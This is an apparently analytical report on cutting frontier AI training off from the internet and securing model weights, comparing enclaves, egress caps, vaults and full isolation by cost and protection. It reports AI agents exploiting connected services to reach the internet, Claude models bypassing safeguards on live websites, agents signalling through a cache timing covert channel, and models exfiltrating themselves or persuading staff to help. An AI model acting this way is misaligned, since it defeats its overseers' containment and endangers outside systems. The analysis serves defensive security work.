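### What stayed connected

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard. Its AI agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. The company says it has fixed software, tightened network restrictions and informed the suppliers. According to Diario TI's account of the October 23 post, the system is still not fully separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires certain connections.

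OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sounds stricter. It lists "network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet" among the company's protections. OpenAI may have closed the remaining connections in the intervening weeks, but the wording more likely means that programs in the cluster can't open connections to arbitrary websites, while a few managed services still communicate with the outside. The October post had a similar aim, to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. On that reading, the cluster has no ordinary internet access but is not air-gapped.

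Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Diario TI reports that neither organization has verified the fixes.

The restriction also ends when a model leaves training. Employees who use a model internally can give it wider access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IThome. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. A model that never had live internet access during RL may therefore get it before release.

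### Anthropic's restriction

On October 9, Anthropic announced that it was limiting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It had found that Claude models had bypassed safeguards and taken unintended actions on real websites. The company considers these cases much less severe than those it reported in July and September. It stopped using some public evaluations and moved others offline.

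It is less clear what Anthropic changed in training. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* presents Anthropic as having moved training offline before OpenAI. But The Tribune's summary of Anthropic's report mentions the internet restriction only for evaluations. For training, it mentions the corrected environments and a continuing review of transcripts. In a test, Anthropic's tools for blocking unsafe web actions stopped every reported case, but this shows only that they can stop known cases.

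### Keeping models in and thieves out

These restrictions mainly protect other people's systems from the model. Protecting the weights from theft is a separate aim, and a measure can serve one without the other. OpenAI's *path to astra* distinguishes misuse by people from unauthorized actions that a model takes without any malicious user. Both risks concern what the model does, whereas a thief can copy the weights without the model doing anything.

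| Measure | Does it stop the model from reaching outside systems? | Does it stop thieves from taking the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the web | It removes the need for live access | Indirectly, by allowing a lower egress limit |
| Sandboxes | Yes, while they hold | Only if the attack starts in a sandbox |
| Monitoring of model activity | It can interrupt an attempt | Only if the model is the thief |
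| Cutting the cluster off from the internet | Yes | Yes, against many remote attacks |
| Egress limit | No, since a harmful command is tiny | Yes, by slowing a theft |

The effect of a stored web on egress can be large. Suppose that 200,000 sandboxes each send a 1 KB request to a live website every 10 seconds. Together they send

200,000 × 1 KB / 10 seconds = 20 MB per second,

or 1.7 TB a day. A cap that allows this traffic would also let a thief take the 1 TB reference model in about 14 hours. If the stored copy is inside the cluster, none of those requests has to leave, and the developer can set the cap for logs and measurements alone. Offline tasks protect the weights only if the developer actually lowers the cap.

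Having the model read stored web pages instead of live ones doesn't change how staff reach the weights. OpenAI noted in 2024 that research infrastructure and the credentials for it are potential targets for attackers during training. Stored pages don't protect the weights from an insider, an attacker who steals a researcher's login, or a state that gets someone into the building.

Monitoring cannot replace a cap on outgoing data. OpenAI aimed in August to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second could carry 450 GB, more than three times the size of the one-bit delta for the reference model. The system also monitors the model's internal activity, reasoning and tool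 use, so it may not detect a person copying the weights.

A stored copy of the web makes some sabotage harder. The developer can screen it once, sign it and check that nobody has changed it, whereas an attacker could alter a live page after the developer had approved it. But a malicious page that gets through the screening will remain in every run until someone finds it.

### What a stored web can and can't replace

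OpenAI's "offline world" includes an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Models can still use browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but they can communicate only with authorized agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Storing the pages is easy. A billion pages at 100 KB each would take up 100 TB, less than the reference model's uncompressed updates in one day of the example run. Coverage is harder. If a task requires 20 pages and the copy contains each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it contains all of them is

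0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

At 99% coverage, the chance rises to 82%. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by writing tasks around pages they know are in the copy. But they can't foresee every page a model might request, and the September lapse began with a search that returned nothing useful. Tasks should therefore have an answer that the model can find offline, or the grader should reward the model for reporting that it can't find one.

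Websites that respond to users are even harder to reproduce offline. A model can learn to find information from saved pages, but to learn to make a booking it needs a site that accepts dates, shows prices and records reservations. The developer must build a working imitation of such a site, and the model may learn habits that fit the imitation better than the real one. Current news and pages behind a login also need special preparation.

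A stored copy of the web makes some training easier. All 16 attempts at a task use the same pages, so a difference in score can't come from a site that changed or failed between attempts. Outside sites also can't slow the run by blocking thousands of simultaneous requests.

OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations still need it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparison of models trained on the live web with models trained on a stored copy, so OpenAI's claim about training is a judgment, and the effect on the quality of its models is unknown.

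More is known about delays and computing costs, although the published figures combine several safety measures.

- The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They covered different work, and OpenAI used them to strengthen its security, so they are mostly a cost of the change and not of running offline.
- Monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, though this varies widely between jobs. If rollouts take up 50 to 77% of an RL run, monitoring all of them adds 10 to 15% to the run's total.
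- OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to search for weaknesses, according to Diario TI. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, every 100 billion would cost $1 million, which is little next to the company's yearly spending on computing. But OpenAI intends to keep testing, and has reserved computing for it.
- The November post says the new safety requirements slow the release of models, without saying by how much or how far the lack of live internet contributes.

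### Can RL be isolated completely?

OpenAI's experience shows that RL on leading models can run without live internet access, but not that the whole operation can run without outside connections. A developer can copy web pages in advance, but it can't do the same with its researchers' daily work or the services that keep a cluster running.

Steven Adler objected to physically separating data centers from the internet, which OpenAI doesn't claim to have done. InfoCom reports that he also questioned whether the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. With Anthropic's restriction, OpenAI is no longer quite alone in limiting live access, but neither company has announced a full air gap for training. Nearly every post by the OpenAI engineer who explained how many resources training needs drew five to ten comments about simply disconnecting the models or securing the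 sandboxes. The engineer considered sandboxing harder than those comments assumed, but still tractable.

Complete isolation looks impractical for everyday RL research as large developers now organize it. It is more plausible for a single large run, because the developer can finalize the tasks, graders and software packages before the run starts. The weights, the stored copy of the web and the sandboxes could then stay behind one boundary while a small team monitored the measurements. The team could drop a faulty task during the run, but a new task or a correction to the training program would have to wait for screening.

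## Can isolation be reserved for the most capable models?

A developer can reserve isolation for its most capable models, but it can't rely only on test results to decide when to isolate one, because by then the model already exists on less protected machines. The developer has to prepare the isolated environment first, and should start any training run that might produce a dangerous model inside it. The model may need isolation for only a few months, or considerably longer if it is far ahead in a field such as hacking.

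### What the thresholds trigger

A threshold scheme requires stricter protection for any model with a specified ability that would make it dangerous in the wrong hands. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what an attacker could get out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

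Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set their own thresholds. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls the models that need its protection "covered models" and lets each developer choose the thresholds that define them.

| Document | Example of a trigger | Security it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 | Any capability threshold the developer sets | SL5, with a weight enclave inside an air-gapped network |
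| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Company plan: research into stronger security, and logs of all critical development work. Recommendation for the whole industry: roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "High": automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": unaided discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in many hardened systems | High: a "High" standard of security controls. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified suitable controls |
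| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A "critical capability level" for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks | A recommended security level, or whatever protection the company judges adequate |

The same model could therefore get very different protection depending on who trained it. Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped while others continued might only let less careful companies take the lead. But it promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

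IFP had criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. The current version of the company's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But it also allows Google DeepMind to accept weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer relied on such a clause, none would have to be the first to strengthen its security.

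### Testing a model that already exists

OpenAI faced the timing problem in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company concluded on the night of August 6, based on tests from the previous few days, that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Some of the work on the model didn't meet the security requirements OpenAI now considered necessary.

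OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights and paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the restrictions that accompanied the rating. These steps would not have recovered the weights if someone had copied them in July.

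The period of weak protection has three parts:

exposed days = days until the next test + days to test and decide + days to move the model.

Suppose testing and deciding take 5 days and moving the model into isolation takes 10. With a test every 30 days, a model that crosses the threshold right after one test stays exposed for 45 days. Weekly tests reduce this to 22 days. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief needs only hours to steal the weights. A limit that makes the theft take 25 days would protect the model for the 22 days but not for the 45.

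A model below the threshold can still be worth stealing, because a thief who copies a checkpoint after 90% of the training has to pay for only the last 10%.

### Three ways to act earlier

Testing during training is the simplest remedy. OpenAI's framework lets the company test a checkpoint during a model's development if its forecasts suggest severe risk before release. Google DeepMind checks various checkpoints after post-training runs for large gains in ability. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

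However, testing more often can make each test worse. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy history that it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An incomplete test can leave a dangerous model in the lower tier. Testing a base model can lead to the same mistake, because the model may do badly until post-training brings out its abilities.

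Forecasting from smaller models gives more notice. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and one trained with 10²⁵ solves 25%. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 15 percentage points, a run of 10²⁶ should reach 40%. If the threshold for isolation is 50%, the developer might decide to train the model on connected machines. But if the forecast could be wrong by 15 points either way, the result could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, so the developer can't rule out crossing the threshold.

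Anthropic's first policy relied on forecasts of this kind. It required a safety buffer, measured as a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. In 2024 the company conceded that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. By February 2026 it was also finding it harder to show that a finished model couldn't automate AI research, and said its judgments had become more subjective than it would like.

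The third remedy is to start every run above a certain size in the enclave. This needs no test, because the developer knows the planned amount of computing in advance. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so the reference model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would put it in the enclave from the first step of training. The developer should count all the computation used to train a model, including its base model. Otherwise a post-training run of 10²⁴ operations on the reference model would fall below the limit.

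Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a limit between the two would have isolated the older model but not its successor. OpenAI also notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A compute limit works better when combined with a comparison to existing models. OpenAI used such a comparison in August 2026, when it required monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

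A developer can also reverse the default by starting every new flagship model in the enclave and moving it out only after tests show that it doesn't need to be there. A mistaken forecast would then slow research, whereas under the usual order it might lead to the model being stolen. The disadvantage is that the enclave has to be large enough for the developer's biggest training run. OpenAI has partly adopted this approach. It now trains all its frontier models without live internet access, whatever their test results, and requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal use or release.

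### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model gives a thief an advantage only until an equally good model is freely available. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If the lag were the same for every ability, a developer could move a model out of the strict tier about four months after its release.

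A short period of protection makes several measures easier. Earlier, a cap of 0.68 GB a day was needed to make the theft of the 1 TB reference model last a year, assuming fourfold compression. To make the theft outlast a lag of 120 days, the cap can be

250 GB / 120 = 2.1 GB a day,

or three times as high. The strict tier also stays small. If the developer finishes a new top model every two months and protects each one for four, it has two in the enclave at any time.

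However, the period begins before release. If a thief takes a model two months before release and an open model catches up four months after release, the thief has had a six-month advantage.

An average also hides differences between fields. Suppose open models are two months behind in general writing, three in programming and seven in hacking. The average is four months, but someone who steals the model for its hacking ability gets a seven-month lead. For a state, it may be better to compare the stolen model with the best one the state could otherwise use, which could be further behind than the open models.

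In cyber operations, even a short lead can have lasting effects, because an attacker can use it to break into systems and stay there. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that this specialized model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. A thief with the same model could attack through such flaws before anyone fixed them and install other ways back in. The release of a comparable open model four months later wouldn't undo those break-ins.

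A hacking model also becomes less valuable as defenders fix the flaws it can find. OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. It also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for them. But fixes help only once people install them, and a thief can use the model on software that OpenAI never examined.

Models that speed up AI research are another exception. Anthropic would consider its research threshold met if, among other things, AI plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If a stolen model did the same for a thief with enough chips, the thief would make eight months of progress in four months. The thief would still have the extra four months of progress after open models had caught up with the stolen one.

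A developer should therefore lower a model's protection only when an open model matches it on the tests that triggered the protection, not when the average gap closes. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company reduce its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

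### What leaks between the tiers

A developer's models share much of their history, so the lower tier often contains more that helps an attacker get at the upper tier than dividing models into tiers assumes.

The most obvious weakness of isolating only the most capable models is that they may share a base model with models outside the enclave. Suppose a developer trains a general assistant and a specialized hacking model from the same base. If only the hacking model is in the enclave, the base is as exposed as when a developer isolates only the last stage of training. A sensible rule is to protect each file according to the strongest model that a thief could cheaply make from it. Under that rule, a base model gets the same protection as the most dangerous model trained from it.

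Both tiers also run much of the same code. An attacker who can read the training program in the lower tier learns how the developer built its best model, and one who can change the program may plant a backdoor that enters the enclave with the next approved version. The outer air gap in the SL5 design helps protect this shared code.

A developer can pass on some of its strongest model's abilities by training a smaller, cheaper model on that model's answers, which are approved to leave the enclave. The smaller model's weights may then be on ordinary servers in many places. OpenAI's framework normally exempts such a model from additional safety measures only if the original was below the High threshold. A developer can limit this leak by running the same threshold tests on the smaller model before choosing its tier. Outsiders can also collect answers, and according to CNA's report, OpenAI is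 seeing more attempts to imitate its models this way.

A company's most capable model may also be its main product. On September 3, two days after the Critical rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Once a top-tier model is on sale, every site that serves it needs the highest level of protection.

### Six months to switch, years to prepare

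The SL5 Task Force aims for a switch within six months of the decision, which depends on early preparation. Laboratories would build the slowest parts in advance and accept the daily restrictions only when a model required them. IFP makes the same case for the United States as a whole, arguing that having the tools ready doesn't in itself slow AI development.

Six months is still longer than the average open-weight lag. If OpenAI had started a six-month switch on August 7, it would have finished in early February 2027, but open models would be due to catch up with Astra around the beginning of January, four months after its release. So the switch would mainly have protected Astra's successors. To protect the first model that needs SL5, a developer has to decide to switch at least six months before that model exists, based on a forecast.

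Much of the preparation takes far longer than six months. The rooms need walls, floors and ceilings that form an unbroken barrier. They also need shielding against radio signals, which builders should include from the start as far as possible. Chips take even more planning. The draft calls for accelerators that can keep their memory closed to a compromised host computer, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, and an AI developer can influence the features only while the chips are being designed. A developer that has already filled its data centers with ordinary chips can't add them through a software update.

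Staffing is another constraint. People with the highest clearances have to go through interviews and reference checks, and the Task Force isn't sure private vetting can be good enough without government help.

Company frameworks leave some of these choices until late. Google DeepMind says it may determine specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework didn't specify controls for Critical models, although the company expected to update it before it had one. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer version. A developer can tighten access rules or encrypt checkpoints within weeks of a worrying test result, but it can't get a shielded building or a new chip that quickly.

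IFP proposes a stopgap for models whose need for SL5 is discovered only after training. The government would build small, highly secure pilot sites that could run such models but not pretrain them, and would use the experience to plan full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. A developer could move its weights to a pilot site and keep using the model there, but it would have to delete the copies on its own machines and wait for a larger secure facility before doing more large-scale training.

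## How do the options compare in protection and cost?

A weight enclave combined with a limit on outgoing data appears to give a developer the most protection for its cost. It protects models while they are in use, and the connected version takes about a year to build. Full isolation would be harder for a state to break, but it would take years, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of its cost to a single developer. None of the options reliably stops an insider, a state with physical access or a saboteur.

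### The price of full isolation

Full isolation here means moving all training and research onto a network with no outside connections, in secured buildings with vetted staff. Commercial models would still run on connected machines, which RAND's SL5 benchmark allows.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's IFP proposal for a national effort, gives the only published estimate of total cost. Nevo expects full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of the security measures from that of the data centers, which developers would need anyway, so the extra cost of isolation is unknown.

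Thiergart and colleagues give no prices for such buildings but describe what they need. For example, the racks in an enclave must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Guards must respond within five minutes to an alarm in any room where protected material is accessible. A developer worried only about theft of weights and keys can follow fewer of these rules than one also worried about sabotage or theft of its research. Building these features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

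The chips don't have a price yet because current ones don't meet the draft's requirements. Some current chips offer a partial version called confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the operating system and the machine's owner can't read (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024). In a benchmark cited by the blogger mohakchugh in *GPU Confidential Computing*, this slowed most inference requests by less than 7%. The same post reports slowdowns of up to 41-fold for training spread over several chips.

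Guarding the rooms takes relatively few people. If two custodians must be present around the clock and each works 40 hours a week, one site needs

2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4

custodians, or nine before holidays and illness. At an illustrative $300,000 each, they would cost $2.7 million a year.

Relocating researchers is a much bigger problem. Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that moving research teams into the data centers would be a very large burden for a company acting alone, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. Thiergart said in 2025 that engineers would be extremely hard to move to the desert and that none of them wanted to go. She added that many technical staff aren't American citizens and that government clearances take too long for the industry. A developer might therefore lose people as well as time. Secured offices in cities would reduce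 the need to move, but not the need for clearances.

Nobody has published a figure for how much full isolation would slow research. OpenAI says only that securing its connected research environments caused great cost and delay. It committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If waiting for reviews left even 1% of that capacity idle, the loss would be about $500 million a year, as much as the cost of custodians for 185 sites.

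Lead times are better documented. Nevo's sprint would take two to three years, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A new site may also have to wait for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, that wait has grown from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Isolating a site that already has power avoids the wait but requires retrofitting the building.

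*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by IST, which hosts the Task Force, predicts that if developers stay on their current path, they will reach SL5 after AI research has been automated. RAND had already said in 2024 that sufficient security would require much more investment than that path would provide.

The burden also depends on what competitors do. Nevo argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't, which is similar to Adler's objection. If every leading developer had to isolate its training, each would still have to pay for the buildings and do research more slowly, but none would fall behind the others because of it.

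### Which attacks each option stops

The table rates each option on its own against the six attack cases. "Stopped" means an attacker in that position can't get or alter the protected weights without finding another way in. "Slowed" means the attack takes more time, money or people. "Unaffected" means the option makes little difference or doesn't cover the copies under attack.

| Option | Outsider reaches storage | Outsider controls serving machines | Insider with research access | State with physical access | Model copies itself out | Saboteur alters weights |
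|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline vault | Stopped | Unaffected | Slowed | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed |
| Isolated last stage | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed | Slowed |
| Most capable models only | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed | Slowed |
| Weight enclave | Stopped | Slowed | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed | Slowed |
| Egress limit | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Unaffected | Slowed | Unaffected |
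| Full isolation of training | Stopped | Unaffected | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |

The enclave in this table is the connected version in an ordinary building, with its own package, log and login servers but no cap on outgoing data. The row for the most capable models is based on the same kind of enclave, including the machines that serve them.

Full isolation of training does not protect the serving machines, which stay connected and hold the same weights. If a developer kept the model for internal use, this entry could change to "stopped". A developer that sells the model also needs an enclave or a cap on outgoing data at the serving sites.

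An enclave stops the outsider who reaches storage because the stored weights are moved into the enclave too. Someone with a stolen password for the company's general storage would still have to break into the enclave. Isolating only the most capable models gets a lower rating because it usually leaves something useful outside, such as a shared base model or a checkpoint from before the tests. The rating would be "stopped" if the developer began the isolation before pretraining and included the base model.

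The vault's rating against insiders is debatable. A researcher can't open a vaulted model alone but still has the current model, which is probably more valuable. A custodian who wants to steal a vaulted model needs only two accomplices, because three of the five key shares are enough to decrypt it. The vault's rating for physical access reflects this split key. A state that takes the tapes can't read them without three shares. An enclave lacks this protection because its machines hold readable weights while they run.

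A vault is more useful for recovering from sabotage than for preventing it, and it doesn't help against a backdoor planted during training. An enclave and an isolated final stage of training make tampering harder by checking the code that runs.

A limit on outgoing data slows an insider who sends weights over the network, but not one who carries them out on a drive. To prevent physical theft, the developer needs servers without usable ports and staff who never handle storage media alone.

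No option, not even full isolation, is rated "stopped" against a model that copies itself out. Thiergart thinks no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, though strong containment could delay its escape. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might communicate by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's agents used a simpler method in the company's security tests, signaling to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load. Such channels are usually slow, so moving terabytes of weights through one would take a very long time. An air gap therefore offers good protection against this kind of theft, but a persuasive model could also ask a person for help.

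### What each option costs

In the next table, "published" marks figures or estimates from a named source, and "inferred" marks conclusions from the examples and calculations in earlier sections.

| Option | Money | Compute | Researchers' time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline vault | Small: storage media, safes, some staff time (inferred) | Almost none (inferred) | About a day for each retrieval (inferred) | Weeks to set up (inferred) |
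| Isolated last stage | Unknown | About 5% of research computing has to move, more with related experiments (inferred) | Reviews for the post-training team (inferred) | Unknown |
| Most capable models only | Unknown | Isolated space for the largest training run (inferred) | Reviews for everyone who works on those models (inferred) | Six months to switch to SL5, after years of preparation (published target) |
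| Weight enclave | Unknown | Under 7% for most inference on protected chips, up to 41-fold for training (published) | One hour of debugging can become 25 (inferred) | 6 to 12 months for a connected version (published) |
| Egress limit | A small team's cost for a demonstration device (published) | 0.1 to 0.3% if the developer re-runs 1% of answers (inferred) | Little for text, more for large outputs (inferred) | Unknown |
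| Full isolation of training | Tens of billions of dollars for national facilities (published) | Unknown | Unknown | Two to three years or more (published) |

Only six of the 24 entries are published, and none of those covers researchers' time, the burden that opponents of isolation stress most. Anthropic doesn't appear to have released any results from its tests of air-gapped work. Until a developer releases such results, claims that isolation is too burdensome or that it adds little burden rest on judgment.

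The delay for a connected enclave is RAND's estimate for its whole set of SL3 controls, so the enclave alone might take less time. The compute overhead applies only if the developer uses confidential computing, which a simpler enclave doesn't need.

The figure for an egress limit comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for checking what a cluster is used for. It describes a gateway that all of a cluster's traffic passes through. The gateway removes signals hidden in the timing of messages and in the technical headers of network packets, which a plain slow port can't do. Its developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team. Ten engineers at an illustrative $500,000 a year would cost $5 million. A version that could handle a large serving site would cost more. A slow port at a training cluster, by contrast, is ordinary network equipment.

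Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued during OpenAI's 2026 pauses, so the pauses add little to these estimates.

### A laboratory with 100,000 chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses them as follows. The flagship is its most capable model, which has its own base.

| Use | Chips | Do they hold the flagship or its base? |
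|---|---|---|
| Experiments with small or old models | 40,000 | No |
| Experiments with the flagship or its base | 10,000 | Yes |
| Pretraining the flagship | 5,000 | Yes |
| Post-training the flagship | 5,000 | Yes |
| Serving the flagship | 10,000 | Yes |
| Serving smaller models | 30,000 | No |

Experiments therefore use 50% of the chips, pretraining 5%, post-training 5% and serving 40%. The final training runs account for a sixth of research computing, which is within the range that Denain and Wu estimated for three real developers.

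| Option | Share of chips covered | Chips left outside that hold the flagship or its base |
|---|---|---|
| Offline vault | 0% | 30,000 |
| Isolated last stage | 5% | 25,000 |
| Most capable model only | 30% | None, if isolation begins before pretraining |
| Weight enclave for all current models | 60% | None |
| Egress limit at every site | 100% | None, though a thief can still send data slowly |
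| Full isolation of training | 60% | 10,000 |

The vault covers no working machines at all, only retired models and old checkpoints.

Isolating only the last training stage covers 5,000 chips, but another 25,000 chips outside the isolated area hold the flagship model or its base model. To protect the base model properly, the laboratory would also have to isolate pretraining and the 10,000 chips used for related experiments. That would raise the isolated share of its chips from 5% to 20% and still leave the serving machines outside.

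Full isolation of training and an enclave for all current models each cover 60% of the chips, but not the same 60%. Full isolation includes the 40,000 chips that run experiments with small or old models, which protects research secrets but not the flagship's weights. It leaves out the 10,000 chips that serve the flagship. If each copy of the weights takes 16 chips, those 10,000 chips hold 625 live copies, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

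Isolating only the flagship model covers half as many chips as putting everything in an enclave. It is the cheapest way to put every live copy of the most valuable model behind a boundary, but the laboratory must know in advance which model that will be. If the laboratory waits for test results after post-training to decide, 10,000 training chips outside the boundary will already have held the weights.

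The laboratory could afford confidential computing for serving the flagship, since a 7% overhead would require 700 extra chips to maintain the same output. For training, a 41-fold slowdown would raise the number of chips needed from 10,000 to 410,000, four times as many as the laboratory owns. The measured slowdown may not apply to clusters of this size, but it shows why the SL5 draft calls for new chip designs from manufacturers.

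### Which options work well together

An enclave and an egress limit fail in different ways, so they complement each other. The enclave makes it harder to get in but does little once an attacker controls a machine inside it. The limit does nothing to keep attackers out, but it gives staff time to find them. The chance of a completed theft is

P(theft) = P(attacker gets in) × P(attacker finishes before discovery).

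Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in each year and a 95% chance of finishing undiscovered. If the enclave lowers the first figure to 4% and the cap lowers the second to 20%, the results are:

| Protection | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 19% |
| Egress limit only | 4% |
| Enclave only | 3.8% |
| Both | 0.8% |

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two measures fail independently. That assumption is wrong if the same administrator can open the enclave and raise the cap, which is a good reason to enforce the cap in hardware.

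The enclave and the cap on outgoing data also make each other more useful. Moving tools and analysis into the enclave allows a lower cap, and the cap limits the damage from a forgotten exception in the enclave's rules.

A cap has another advantage over monitoring. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that lost computing time makes it harder to decide on containment. In the example laboratory, stopping the 30,000 chips that hold the flagship or its base for a day would cost

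30,000 × 24 hours × $2 = $1.44 million

at the price per chip-hour in DeepSeek's accounts. A weekly false alarm would cost $75 million a year, so staff might hesitate to act on a real one. A hardware cap works while they are deciding.

Keeping the late pretraining checkpoints in a vault also makes an isolated final training stage more useful, but only if researchers stop using the base model outside that stage. Otherwise, a thief can get the same weights elsewhere.

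A vault adds almost no protection against theft for a widely served model, because locking up one copy does not protect the other 625. FAI describes a checkpoint as both a way to recover a training run and a portable copy of the model. Keeping a checkpoint in a vault still allows recovery without adding to the risk that a copy is stolen.

An egress limit around a fully isolated network would add little protection against remote attackers, because they have no connection to use. Egress limits around each enclave inside the network are still useful against insiders and models.

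### What to adopt first

The evidence favors starting with the cheap measures that others depend on and ordering the items with long lead times at the same time. The developer can decide later whether to use those items.

1. Find every copy of the weights, delete those nobody needs and put retired models in a vault. This takes weeks, and any stray copy would undermine all the later steps.
2. Measure outgoing data and cap it, beginning with training and research clusters. They need to send out little, so the cap can be low from the start.
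3. Build a connected enclave with its own servers and administrators, and move the current models into it. The next flagship should start there before pretraining.
4. Add tighter caps and checks on answers at serving sites. These take longer because customers' traffic varies and the checks are still experimental.
5. Switch to full isolation if a model becomes so valuable or dangerous that the developer expects top-priority state operations against it.

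Work on the fifth step has to begin alongside the first, because chips, buildings and power lines can take years. The developer can use the secured rooms and better chips for ordinary connected research until it needs them for the fifth step, so preparing early costs money but takes little time away from research. The secure inference centers that RAND proposed could provide practice, though RAND doesn't appear to have published a price for one.

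Isolating only the final training stage doesn't appear in this list. It makes sense as the first step towards a larger enclave if post-training is the easiest work to move. As a permanent arrangement, it leaves the base model exposed and still requires most of the procedures that slow researchers down.

A developer that mainly fears state attackers might reasonably move its most important work to a secured site first. But the early steps have such low costs that there is little reason to postpone them.

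### Do partial measures create false assurance?

A partial measure can make a developer less safe if people overestimate how much it protects them. Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur with a commercial interest in the subject, made a version of this argument in a talk covered by Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*. He said the isolation that failed at OpenAI in July was a software setting on a shared cloud machine, and that the models got around it through one overlooked service. In his view, conventional network defenses had always relied on a skilled person needing weeks to find a single misconfigured machine, and AI has removed that protection.

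Vaughan was talking mainly about power grids and water systems, where he wants operators to physically cut the connection and keep AI out of the isolated network. An AI developer can follow only the first part of this advice, because the system being isolated is the AI. But his description of the July failure also fits the September one.

False assurance does the most harm when it changes behavior. Suppose a new measure halves the annual risk of theft for each copy from 1% to 0.5%, and managers feel safe enough to allow 30 copies instead of 10. The chance of losing at least one rises from 9.6% to

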